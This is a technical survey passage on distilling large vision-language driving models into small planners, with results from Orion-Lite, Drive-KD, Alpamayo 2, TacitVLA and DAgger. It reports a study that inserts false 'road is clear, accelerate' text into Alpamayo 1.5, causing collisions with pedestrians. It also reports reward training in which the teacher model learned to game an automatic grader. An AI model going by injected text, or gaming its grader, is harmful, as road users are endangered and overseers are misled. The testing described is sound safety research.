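*Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) keeps most of the teacher and shrinks only the language model. The teacher, ORION, consists of an image encoder, a module that adds information from earlier frames, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a planner. During driving, the language model serves as a feature extractor and writes no text. It receives the image features with a fixed prompt and outputs a single planning token, from which the planner generates the trajectory.

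The student has a decoder with six layers and 0.1 billion parameters in place of the language model. It drops the text prompt and learns to produce the same planning token from the same image features. If the token has $C$ numbers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mimic}}=\frac{1}{C}\left\lVert t^S-t^T\right\rVert_1$$

Here $t^S$ is the student's planning token and $t^T$ is the teacher's. The student's token goes into a copy of the teacher's planner, so the model deployed in the car keeps the final projection to the teacher's size. Gu and colleagues also supervise the student with ground truth, penalizing collisions, road-boundary crossings and distance from the recorded path. They freeze the image encoder and the memory module, and train the decoder and the planner on 950 clips, which takes about 20 hours on one workstation graphics card.

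| | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort (higher is better) | Open-loop error | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION (teacher) | 77.7 | 54.6% | 17.4 | 0.68 m | 806 ms |
| Orion-Lite | 80.6 | 55.5% | 10.3 | 0.79 m | 267 ms |
| Imitation of the teacher only | 76.0 | 50.7% | | | |
| Ground truth only | 73.9 | 50.0% | | | |

Memory use falls from 31 to 8 GB. The new decoder is 150 times faster than the language model, but the whole system is only three times faster because it keeps the teacher's heavy image encoder. The two totals imply that the language model took about 543 ms and everything else about 263 ms, so even an instantaneous decoder would leave the system at more than twice the 100 ms limit. These times come from an A6000 workstation card.

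The planning token evidently does not require a large network. A four-layer decoder scored 81.5, slightly more than the six-layer version, and decoders with more than six layers did worse. Gu and colleagues chose six layers because that version did better across a range of driving skills.

They also compared ways of measuring the difference between tokens. In an open-loop test, the absolute difference gave a collision rate of 0.54% and the squared difference 0.60%. They attribute the lower rate to the absolute difference being more tolerant of outliers. If one number in a token is off by 10 and a hundred others by 0.1 each, the outlier makes up 99% of the squared loss but only half of the absolute loss. This explanation is doubtful because the Huber loss, which squares small differences but treats large ones like the absolute loss, also tolerates outliers, yet it had the highest collision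 rate, 0.70%. The validation set had only 50 clips, so these differences may well be due to chance.

### Do students surpass their teachers?

Gu and colleagues conclude that their student surpasses its teacher, since the student's driving score is 2.9 points higher. There is little other evidence for this.

The success rates of 55.5% and 54.6% differ by two routes out of 220, and chance alone could easily shift such a rate by three percentage points. The student also leads by 5.8 points in the average over five driving skills, but four of those points come from giving way, where it scores 50% and the teacher 30%. All the paper's scores for giving way are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test had ten routes and that the student probably succeeded on two more of them than the teacher.

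A more serious problem is that the paper reports two different scores for what appears to be the same student. Trained on ground truth alone, with ORION's frozen encoder, the student scores 73.9 in the comparison of losses and 77.4 in a comparison of image encoders. This 3.5-point gap is larger than the distilled student's lead over its teacher, so if the set-ups are identical, a second training run could erase that lead. The benefit of distillation is also uncertain, since it is 6.7 points measured from the lower score and 3.2 from the higher.

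The student is clearly worse than the teacher on two measures. Its comfort score is 10.3, compared with 17.4 for the teacher, and its planned path is on average 0.79 m from the recorded one, compared with 0.68 m for the teacher.

Gu and colleagues attribute the higher driving score to regularisation, meaning that distillation keeps the student from memorising its training data. A recorded trajectory includes chance events, such as a driver braking late. The teacher's planning token is a smoother target because the teacher has learned from many similar clips. As evidence, they trained ORION itself for 24 passes through the data instead of 18. Its driving score fell from 77.7 to 77.1 and its success rate from 54.6% to 50.7%. The first drop is negligible, but the second is nearly nine routes and looks like overfitting.

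The explanation is plausible, and it would explain why the two signals together worked better than either alone. With imitation alone, the student stayed below its teacher at 76.0. A student that also learns from recordings can correct some of the teacher's errors, and so can outperform it. Repeated training runs from different random starting points would show whether this student did. For now, the results support the weaker claim that the small decoder drives about as well as the language model on these routes.

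That may be partly because the routes can be driven without a language model. Gu and colleagues recommend adding rarer and more complex scenarios to Bench2Drive to find out where the large model's knowledge makes a difference.

Other reports of students outperforming their teachers are similarly limited. For example, Yu and colleagues' student beat its teacher on parts of the NAVSIM score but not on the total.

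### Why distillation matters more for some students

Developers can't put the teacher in the car, so it is more useful to compare a student with the same small network trained without a teacher. Without distillation, RT-VLA loses 51 points, but Orion-Lite loses only 3 to 7.

Part of the reason is that even the version of Orion-Lite trained on ground truth alone starts with ORION's image encoder, memory module and planner, which were trained for driving together with the language model. Only the decoder is trained from scratch. RT-VLA's student uses a different image encoder from its teacher's, with general-purpose training on images, and has to learn what matters for driving.

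Gu and colleagues measured how much the inherited encoder is worth by training Orion-Lite on ground truth alone with different encoders:

| Image encoder | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, frozen | 54.3 | 21.8% |
| General-purpose, trained further on driving | 72.4 | 47.3% |
| ORION's, frozen | 77.4 | 51.8% |

Copying the teacher's encoder therefore itself transfers knowledge, and it scored 23 points higher than using a frozen general-purpose encoder. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a general-purpose encoder reached 72.4 after ordinary training on recorded driving (middle row), more than twice the score of RT-VLA's student without distillation.

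The two systems also differ in many other ways, including their cameras, training data and planners, so the remaining gap has no single obvious cause. RT-VLA's student may be unusually hard to train on waypoints alone, and its score of 34.05 may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline. SimLingo-BASE supports this suspicion because it scored 85.94 without SimLingo as a teacher, since SimLingo was an extension of it. The 51-point gain shows that distillation greatly improved this particular student, but it does not show that small models in general need a teacher to drive well.

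The result for TCP-traj, an older camera-only planner, falls in between. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, it scored 59.9 with features from an expert model and 49.3 without them. Success at overtaking rose from 6.7% to 24.3% with the features, but success at merging fell from 17.1% to 8.9%.

### Matching attention instead of features

*Drive-KD* (Lian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains small vision-language models to answer questions about driving scenes and to copy the teacher's attention. In each layer of such a model, every token draws information from other tokens according to weights that add up to 1. When the model answers a question about a cyclist, the word "cyclist" might put much of its weight on the part of the image with the bicycle. The table of these weights has one row and one column per token, whatever the length of the feature lists. If teacher and student divide the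 input into the same tokens, their tables are the same size and the developer needs no projection to compare them.

Models compute several such tables in parallel, so Lian and colleagues average them first. For text tokens $i$ and image tokens $j$, the loss is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's averaged weights:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\left(\bar A^{S}_{ij}-\bar A^{T}_{ij}\right)^2$$

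$\mathcal T$ is the set of text tokens and $\mathcal V$ the set of image tokens.

To choose the layers, they examined the models' features on 1,000 images. Features for perception questions were most consistent across images in the first layer, and those for planning questions had a peak in consistency in the second-to-last. They therefore matched these two layers for perception and planning, and a broad range of middle layers for reasoning. Later tests supported the choice for perception, where the first layer scored 43.1 and the second-to-last 40.9, and for planning, where the second-to-last scored 53.0 and the first 49.4.

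The full method uses three teachers, one for each skill, and their corrections can conflict with each other or with the human-written answers. Each loss has a gradient, which determines how a training step changes the student's parameters. Let $g_a$ be the gradient from the human answers and $g_d$ the one from distillation. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that $g_d\cdot g_a<0$, the method removes the conflicting part of $g_d$:

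$$g_d\leftarrow g_d-\frac{g_d\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\,g_a$$

If $g_a=(1,0)$ and $g_d=(-1,2)$, their sum is $(0,2)$, so the student would learn nothing from the human answers in this step. The correction changes $g_d$ to $(0,2)$, which makes the sum $(1,2)$. A further round of corrections then removes conflicts between the three skills. Training with three teachers and both corrections gave a reasoning score of 33.2, compared with 25.7 without the corrections and 29.1 with no teacher.

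The table gives scores on DriveBench, a set of questions about driving scenes. In the four rows from "human answers only" to "attention, one teacher", a separate student learned each skill.

| | Perception | Reasoning | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, untuned | 33.3 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Human answers only | 40.9 | 29.1 | 45.6 | 38.5 |
| Plus the teacher's word probabilities | 39.6 | 28.2 | 43.4 | 37.0 |
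| Plus the teacher's features | 41.3 | 31.7 | 45.0 | 39.3 |
| Plus attention, one teacher | 43.1 | 34.3 | 53.0 | 43.5 |
| Plus attention, three teachers | 43.5 | 33.2 | 55.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, untuned | 40.1 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 78 billion parameters, untuned | 42.0 | 47.2 | 36.3 | 41.8 |

After training with three 8-billion-parameter teachers, the smallest model has a higher average score than an untuned model 78 times its size, and it needs 4.1 GB of memory instead of 172 GB. But the large model was not trained on the 10,500 human answers used to train the student. Training on those answers alone raised the student's average by 13 points, and copying attention from one teacher per skill added another five.

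Part of the 13 points may also come from the style of the answers. A language model grades them, and for perception questions it gives up to 40 of the 100 points for describing the object, its position and the surroundings. The training examples contain such descriptions, so the student learned to include them. This raises its score relative to untuned models but does not affect the comparison between students.

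The grader's scores vary by about one or two points from run to run, and Lian and colleagues average five runs. Copying attention improves planning by more than seven points, well above this variation. The losses of 0.9 to 2.3 points from copying word probabilities are less certain. Lian and colleagues found that the models spread their probabilities more widely on driving questions than on general ones, and they consider the probabilities too noisy to copy.

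Reasoning is the distilled student's weakest skill, at 33.2 against 41.2 for the untuned 8-billion-parameter model. With a larger teacher of 38 billion parameters, the student's reasoning score fell to 29.2, although its planning score rose slightly. A student with 2 billion parameters did benefit, and its average rose from 45.4 to 46.3. A teacher can evidently be too large for its student, at least when the student has to copy the teacher's internal activity. All of these models answered questions rather than driving, so the planning score measures how well a model describes a sensible action.

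### Learning alongside a language model

In the methods described so far, the developer finishes training the teacher before the student starts. Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, train both together in a system called DiMA. A vision-based planner and a multimodal language model share one scene encoder, which turns camera images into features. Training adjusts this shared encoder in response to the language model's errors as well. Additional training tasks encourage features that carry meaning and are useful for planning. In the car, the planner can run with or without the language model.

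On nuScenes, DiMA had a 37% lower trajectory error and an 80% lower collision rate than the same planner trained conventionally. In unusual scenarios, its trajectory error was 44% lower. Most of this improvement seems to come from sharing the encoder and from the extra tasks. Hegde and colleagues also trained the planner's second-to-last features to resemble the language model's, but this lowered the error only from 0.52 to 0.48 m and the collision rate from 0.21% to 0.19%. All of these tests were open-loop, and the change in collisions corresponds to about one frame of the small nuScenes validation set.

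DiMA compares the student's features with the teacher's using KL divergence, a measure designed for probabilities. Gu and colleagues object that features first have to pass through softmax, which distorts them. Softmax turns the features 1, 2, 3 and the features 11, 12, 13 into the same probabilities, so the loss is zero even though every number is off by 10. When they tried KL divergence in Orion-Lite, it gave the same open-loop position error as the absolute difference but a higher collision rate, 0.63% compared with 0.54%.

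A teacher with a completely different structure can still supply features through text. In *VERDI*, Feng, Mei and colleagues (2025) show a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model recorded drives, including what happened next. The model describes the scene, the movements of other road users and the car's own action. A text encoder converts each description into a list of numbers, and a small planner learns to align its perception, prediction and planning features with these lists. The loss depends only on the angle between the planner's features and the encoded text. In the car, the planner runs without the language model, at the same speed as before.

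On nuScenes, the planner's average position error fell from 0.72 to 0.65 m. On HUGSIM, its overall closed-loop score rose from 0.186 to 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its collision-avoidance score rose from 0.597 to 0.659. Route completion fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.4%, which Feng and colleagues attribute mainly to the planner stopping before a likely crash. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the overall score fell from 0.154 to 0.115.

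Feng and colleagues also report that their 58-million-parameter planner scored almost five times as high as NVIDIA's 11-billion-parameter Alpamayo. But Alpamayo completed only 4% of its routes and hardly ever hit anything, so it was probably barely moving. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a small planner compares with a large model that is working properly. Feng and colleagues did not test the planner against its own teacher.

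To check that the content of the descriptions mattered, they replaced the text features with random numbers in a smaller experiment. The position error was 2.08 m without any teacher, 4.90 m with random numbers and 1.94 m with the real descriptions. But random targets are bound to do harm, because the planner uses some of its capacity to fit noise. Pairing each scene with the description of a different one would better test whether the planner learns the reasons for a particular decision or only the general vocabulary of driving.

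## Passing on the teacher's reasoning

A developer can pass on the reasons for a manoeuvre more directly in language. The two sets of waypoints might look the same for the cyclist and the flooded road, but "Slow down because a cyclist is moving into the lane" includes the reason. Text also takes up so little space that five million reasoning traces of about 200 bytes each fit in a gigabyte.

The developer can train the student to write such traces while it drives, which adds delay. Alternatively, the student can learn from the traces during training and then drive without writing any.

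### Learning to write the trace

To train a student that writes, the developer treats the teacher's trace for each clip as the correct text. If $x$ is the student's input and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the tokens of the trace, training minimises

$$L_{\text{trace}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(r_i\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher and student can have different vocabularies and structures.

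The loss counts every token equally, although a single word may name the cause of the decision. A student can reach a low loss with fluent traces that name the wrong cause. Suppose a trace has 40 tokens, one of which is "cyclist". A student that is certain of the other 39 but gives "cyclist" a probability of only 10% has an average loss of 0.058. A student that gives every token a probability of 94% has a slightly higher loss, 0.062, even though it nearly always names the cyclist.

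NVIDIA's traces follow a format called Chain of Causation, which links a driving decision to the things in the scene that caused it. *Alpamayo-R1* introduced the format and a dataset built with automatic labelling and human review.

### From Alpamayo 2 Super to Alpamayo 2 Edge

For its earlier Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA already recommended that a large model in the data centre write traces and trajectory labels for smaller ones to learn from. In the Alpamayo 2 family, the 34-billion-parameter Super is the teacher and Edge is the student. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site also known as Leiphone, describes how NVIDIA produces the traces:

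1. Software converts each recorded trajectory into a sequence of meta-actions, which are high-level manoeuvres such as yielding, stopping or changing lanes.
2. It selects the moments at which the meta-action changes.
3. A vision-language model writes a trace for each of these moments, linking what is visible to what the car did.
4. Further checks test whether the images support the explanation and whether the described action matches the trajectory.

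Only the moments when the driver made a new decision are labelled, because labelling every frame would fill the training set with near-identical descriptions of a car keeping its lane.

NVIDIA's model card for Super lists roughly 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million traces, or one trace for every 112 seconds of driving. The previous models had 80,000 hours and 3 million traces. The card gives the newer figures for Super's own training, while 雷峰网 cites them when describing how Edge learned from Super's labels. Both models may have used the same recordings, but Super is very unlikely to have written the traces it learned from, so it is unclear how many of the 3.7 million came from Super and how many from an earlier labelling model.

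NVIDIA gives Edge's size as a round 2 billion parameters, while 雷峰网 reports 2.45 billion for the language model and 0.2 billion for the action component. Together, these make Edge about a thirteenth of Super's size.

Super's labels are far from perfect. NVIDIA used an internal model to score how similar Super's traces were to those of human experts on 8,000 clips. Super scored 0.652, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.450. NVIDIA reports the same two numbers for a separate test in which the models answered questions about driving scenes, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unusual driving scenes, Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

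Super also draws a box around each object it refers to, so a reviewer or a program can check whether the cyclist in the trace exists. When it answered questions about scenes, its boxes overlapped the annotated ones by 0.71 on average (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL.

By default, Super is given the car's future path when it writes a label. This helps it describe the manoeuvre correctly, but can also lead it to make up a plausible reason for the manoeuvre. If a driver brakes because she has missed her exit, the path shows only that the car slows down, and Super may name a pedestrian on the pavement as the cause. Edge would then learn to associate pedestrians on the pavement with braking. For clips without a recorded future, Super can predict a trajectory and explain that instead, so if the trajectory is wrong, the explanation will justify the mistake.

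Edge's language model learns to predict both the trace and a tokenised version of the future trajectory. According to 雷峰网, this training does not use the action component's errors to update the language model. This protects the language model's understanding of the scene from interference, but it also means those errors can't correct that understanding when it is wrong.

### When Edge treats a scene as routine

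On an empty motorway, a reasoning trace would record only that the car is keeping its lane. In such scenes, Edge can replace the trace with a single special token that marks the situation as routine. Image processing and trajectory generation continue as usual.

雷峰网 notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no separate risk classifier, so Edge has to learn from its training data when to write out its reasoning. The same network that interprets the scene also determines whether to reason about it in text. If it misses a pedestrian between two parked vans, it treats the street as routine, and the error affects both the trajectory and the decision to skip the text.

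How NVIDIA selects moments to label may add to the problem. It labels moments when the driver's behaviour changes, but danger doesn't always cause a change. If a driver passes a child at the kerb without slowing down and nothing happens, the recording contains no new manoeuvre, so the moment isn't labelled. If NVIDIA uses the stretches between labelled moments as examples of routine driving, Edge learns that a child at the kerb is routine.

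Such mistakes would barely lower average scores. If 1% of scenes need a trace and Edge skips it in a tenth of those, it would still choose correctly in 99.9% of all scenes, as long as it made no other mistakes.

Edge makes a new decision a fraction of a second later, so it can recover if the pedestrian becomes easier to see. The developer could also make Edge skip the trace less often by accepting the routine token only when its probability is above, say, 99%. This would produce more unnecessary traces, each of which delays the trajectory.

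### Grading the traces

Nobody can read millions of traces, so NVIDIA built AlpaJudge, a model that grades them, and calibrated it against human ratings. When developing Edge, NVIDIA used AlpaJudge to evaluate traces, select training examples and provide rewards for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely.

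雷峰网 describes two versions of AlpaJudge. One compares a trace with a reference text and receives no images, so it can't check either text against the scene. The other works without a reference. It receives images from the two forward cameras, the car's past and future meta-actions, and the trace. Its grade depends on five criteria:

- whether the trace matches the action
- whether the action is safe
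- whether the stated causes are visible
- whether the trace leaves out anything important
- whether the causes and the decision fit together

The first two criteria make up 60% of the grade. Because this version needs to know what the car did next, NVIDIA can use it only offline. The judge also doesn't see the images from Edge's side and rear cameras, so it can't check a trace that mentions, for example, a motorcycle approaching from behind.

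When NVIDIA used AlpaJudge to select training examples, the share of traces with middling grades, which leave the student the most room to improve, rose from 27% to 81%. Low grades are harder to interpret because they may result from either a bad label or a difficult scene that the model does not yet handle well. People still have to review the low-graded traces, since discarding them all would remove some of the scenes from which the student has most to learn.

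An experiment on Super shows why the calibration matters. NVIDIA trained the model with two different rewards and compared the rise in its automatic score with the rise in human ratings:

| Reward used in training | Rise in automatic score | Rise in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reward | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| AlpaJudge | 10.2% | 11.4% |

A developer who looked only at the automatic score would have chosen the wrong model. With the baseline reward, Super evidently learned to produce text that got high scores from the automatic grader but that people did not like. For instance, it might have mentioned a safe distance in every trace, whether or not distance mattered.

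The experiment used the teacher, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in Edge. Human raters can judge whether a trace is accurate and sensible, but they can't tell by reading it whether it influenced the trajectory.

### Replacing the text to see whether the car reacts

A trace can agree with the trajectory without influencing it, because the model may derive both from the same images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested this by replacing the model's text with their own while keeping all other inputs the same. If the text influences the trajectory, the trajectory should change in the direction the new text implies. As a control, they fed each model's own text back in by the same procedure, and the trajectory did not change in any of 24 experiments.

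They ran the tests in CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, on models including ORION, the teacher of Orion-Lite. They took a text that ORION had generated when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. They then measured how far ahead the model's plan put the car after three seconds, compared with its normal plan.

| Text inserted | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change |
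|---|---|---|
| ORION's text from a moment of braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text affects ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. Shuffling the words made almost no difference, and a meaningless string had nearly twice the effect of the original. Of the texts the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. This fits the result for Orion-Lite, which replaces the language model with a small decoder and drives about as well as ORION.

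ORION had looked more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5 in a simpler test, in which Nguyen and colleagues compared the action stated in the text with what the car did. For ORION, the two agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. The researchers explain that the Alpamayo models brake early, so the car is already crawling while the text still calls for braking. Agreement between text and action is therefore a poor measure of whether one causes the other.

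Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the empty road, a text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 m, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. A text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. The false warnings had a larger effect when the model drove in a closed loop. After 5.9 s, the warning about a car had left the vehicle 20.1 m behind its normal position, and the warning about a pedestrian had left it 14.9 m behind.

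The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text outweighed the images when the obstacle was small, but not when a car filled the lane, though there were only four trials per obstacle. The Alpamayo models learned from real video, but NVIDIA's licence terms kept the researchers from testing them on similar images. The unfamiliar simulator images probably made the models rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit. They expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads.

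In the older Alpamayo R1, the text had only a third to a fifth as much influence as in Alpamayo 1.5. The newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, and NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to make its text and actions consistent. The researchers think the reinforcement learning strengthened the link between the two. If so, it made the traces better explanations of the car's actions, but it also increased the effect of a wrong trace on those actions.

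The reasoning traces were often wrong in these tests. With a pedestrian in the lane more than 20 m ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's traces included things that weren't there in 19% of steps and omitted the pedestrian in 24%. On a suburban route, the model got stuck in all four attempts because its traces described imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

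Edge's routine token could have a similar effect to the false "road is clear" text. In training, the token presumably appears mostly before uneventful trajectories, so the action component may learn to associate it with scenes that require no reaction. A wrongly chosen token would then do more harm than a missing trace, because it would bias the trajectory towards continuing as before. A developer could test this by inserting the token in scenes where Edge normally generates a trace and measuring how the trajectory changes.

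### Traces that the car never writes

If the text can mislead the action component, a developer may prefer a student that learns from traces but drives without them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-AD*, use a vision-language model as a teacher only during training. For the recorded scenes, it supplies free text about the reasons for driving a certain way, as well as labels for the action in a fixed format. Both become extra training targets for an ordinary planner that outputs trajectories. In general form, the loss is

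$$L=L_{\text{trajectory}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{reasons}}+\beta\,L_{\text{action}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the extra targets. A planner without a language model can't write sentences, so the developer has to convert the reasons into a form that it can predict, as Feng and colleagues did with VERDI's text encoder.

The extra targets help because the planner predicts them and the trajectory from shared layers. To predict a reason that involves a cyclist, the planner has to represent the cyclist in its features, and the part that computes the trajectory can then use this information.

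Xu and colleagues report more accurate plans and fewer collisions on nuScenes, and better route completion and driving scores in closed-loop tests. The closed-loop gains are more convincing because the nuScenes validation set is small. However, the overall gain does not show how much the reasons helped and how much the action labels did. A label such as "turn left" may help a planner a good deal without teaching it why the turn is safe.

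Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, isolate the effect of the text. They trained three versions of a 3.9-billion-parameter driving model on the same recordings, a corpus of 3.8 million driving events with traces in the Chain of Causation format:

- The first version learned only to drive.
- The second learned to write traces, and its action component could read them. In the car, it has to finish the trace before it can compute a trajectory.
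- The third, TacitVLA, also learned to write traces, but a mask prevented its action component from reading them. It can therefore compute the trajectory immediately.

If $c$ is the camera and motion input, $r$ the trace and $a$ the action, the second version learns $\pi(a\mid c,r)$ and TacitVLA learns $\pi(a\mid c)$. During driving, the second version generates $r$ from $c$, so the trace adds no information about the scene beyond the input. Generating it only gives the model more computation before it acts. In TacitVLA, the reasoning can affect the trajectory only through the features the language model developed while learning to write traces.

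The closed-loop test used 441 scenes in NVIDIA's simulator, with three drives in each.

| | No traces in training | Writes traces while driving | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Scenes passed | 50.1% | 56.4% | 55.8% |
| At-fault collisions | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Leaving the road | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Distance between infractions | 0.87 km | 1.01 km | 0.87 km |
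| Open-loop error (minADE₆) | 1.166 m | 1.140 m | 1.116 m |
| Time per decision (H100) | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

Training on reasoning traces raised the scene score by about six points, and generating the traces in the car did not raise it further. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough. TacitVLA also came within 2.5 points of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1, which scored 55.0% on the same scenes with twice as many cameras.

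The safety figures support this conclusion less well. TacitVLA had about as many at-fault collisions as the model trained without traces, and exactly the same distance between infractions. At-fault collisions and departures from the road add up to 16.4% without traces and 16.7% for TacitVLA, so TacitVLA's additional passes must have come from scenes that the other model failed for different reasons. The version that wrote traces while driving had the lowest rates of both collisions and departures. It had at-fault collisions in about 16 fewer of the 1,323 drives than TacitVLA, a difference that could be chance. Still, the text may help in the few scenes where a collision is close, and that would barely change a scene score.

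The same uncertainty applies to Edge. On average, a model that has learned from traces seems to lose little when it leaves out the text, so occasionally skipping it by mistake may not matter much. But TacitVLA's action component was trained without access to traces, whereas Edge's uses the language model's traces, and a model that has learned to rely on the text may perform worse without it.

TacitVLA shows what a small model can gain from traces, but its three versions are all the same size, so none is a compressed copy of a larger network. Lu and colleagues mention several models that compress the reasoning step itself by computing a few internal vectors, instead of writing words, before they act. This keeps some of the extra computation and avoids most of the delay, but people can't read the vectors.

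Text has a clearer advantage when the model needs to remember something that is no longer visible. TacitVLA wrote down each step while the robot was moving and read these notes before its next decision. In a task that required pressing a button a certain number of times, it succeeded in 74.3% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for the version without text. The driving models kept no such notes. Notes might help a car remember who arrived first at a four-way stop.

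### Comments written after the drive

A car that drives without producing text leaves no explanation when something goes wrong. RT-VLA's language branch is meant to provide one. Huang and colleagues trained the driving part first, froze it, and then trained the language branch on reference comments and the word probabilities of its teacher, SimLingo. In the last step, the branch wrote its own comments, and training brought its probabilities for each word closer to SimLingo's.

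A language model graded the comments by comparing them with the reference comments:

| | Driving score | Commentary score |
|---|---|---|
| RT-VLA trained without the teacher | 34.05 | 44.6 |
| RT-VLA after distillation | 85.17 | 47.0 |
| RT-VLA after training on its own comments | 85.17 | 50.9 |
| SimLingo (teacher) | 85.07 | 51.8 |

By this measure, the finished student's comments are almost as good as its teacher's, scoring 50.9 against 51.8. In the main comparison, Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that the student preserves most of the teacher's ability to explain. But the score has little to do with driving. In the first row of the table, the student trained without the teacher could hardly drive, yet its comments scored only 6.3 points below the finished student's.

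The comments are weak evidence of why the car acted, because the driving part doesn't use them and the language branch isn't trained to report what the driving part relied on. The branch's training rewards a comment for resembling the reference and SimLingo's wording. If the car brakes for a shadow while a pedestrian is nearby, the most likely comment is that it braked for the pedestrian. That comment would be plausible and get a good grade, but it would lead the engineers to investigate the wrong cause.

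The comments can still help show what the student has perceived, since the language and driving branches use features from the same image encoder. If the language branch describes a red light correctly, the information was probably available to the driving branch too, and the error arose after the encoder. If the comment omits the light, the encoder may have missed it, or the language branch may have failed to describe it.

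In one of the failures Huang and colleagues analysed, the car missed a fork in its route. The comments suggested it was trying to follow a black car ahead. To test this, an engineer could remove the black car from the stored images and run the driving part again. If the new trajectory takes the fork, the explanation is probably right, and if not, the cause lies elsewhere.

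## Training the student on its own mistakes

Nearly all the students described so far learned from recorded scenes, in which the car was always where a competent driver had put it. On the road, the student's own decisions determine what its cameras capture next, so a student can match the recordings closely and still drive badly.

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) further trained LTFv6, a small camera-based planner, on recorded human drives. Its average position error over three seconds fell from 4.34 to 0.60 m. But its closed-loop score in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim also fell, from 26.5% to 12.8%, and the share of scenes in which it caused collisions rose from 10.2% to 26.0%.

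### How small errors build up

Suppose the student lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb. The recorded drivers hardly ever did this, so the training data contain few examples of steering back. The student's next decision is then less reliable and may take the car further off course, into situations that are even rarer in the data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that occur when the teacher drives, then

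$$J_{\text{student}}\le J_{\text{teacher}}+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ decisions, and in the worst case all the later decisions go wrong too.

The bound is better if the student has the error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself:

$$J_{\text{student}}\le J_{\text{teacher}}+u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is a small constant if the teacher can always recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if a mistake cannot be corrected, in which case the second bound is no better than the first.

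The table assumes ten decisions a second, one disagreement per thousand decisions and $u=5$.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Added cost, plain imitation | Added cost, trained on its own situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 | up to 10 | up to 0.5 |
| 20 s | 200 | up to 40 | up to 1 |
| 60 s | 600 | up to 360 | up to 3 |

These are worst cases, and most drives go better. The comparison also makes the second method look better than it is, because a low error rate is harder to reach in the student's own situations, which are more varied than the teacher's.

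### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to train for the second bound. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The teacher drives, and the developer trains a first student on the recordings.
2. The student drives. In early rounds, the teacher can make some of the decisions, so that a poor student does not spend the whole round stuck in one place.
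3. For every situation that came up, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues proved that if $u$ is constant, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$. After that many rounds, one of the resulting students has an error rate, in the situations its own driving leads to, close to the lowest that any single student could reach on the collected data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply to modern driving models.

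DAgger worked well in a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Training the student on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a student trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so it had never demonstrated what to do next to an obstacle.

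### Correcting a plan as the student writes it

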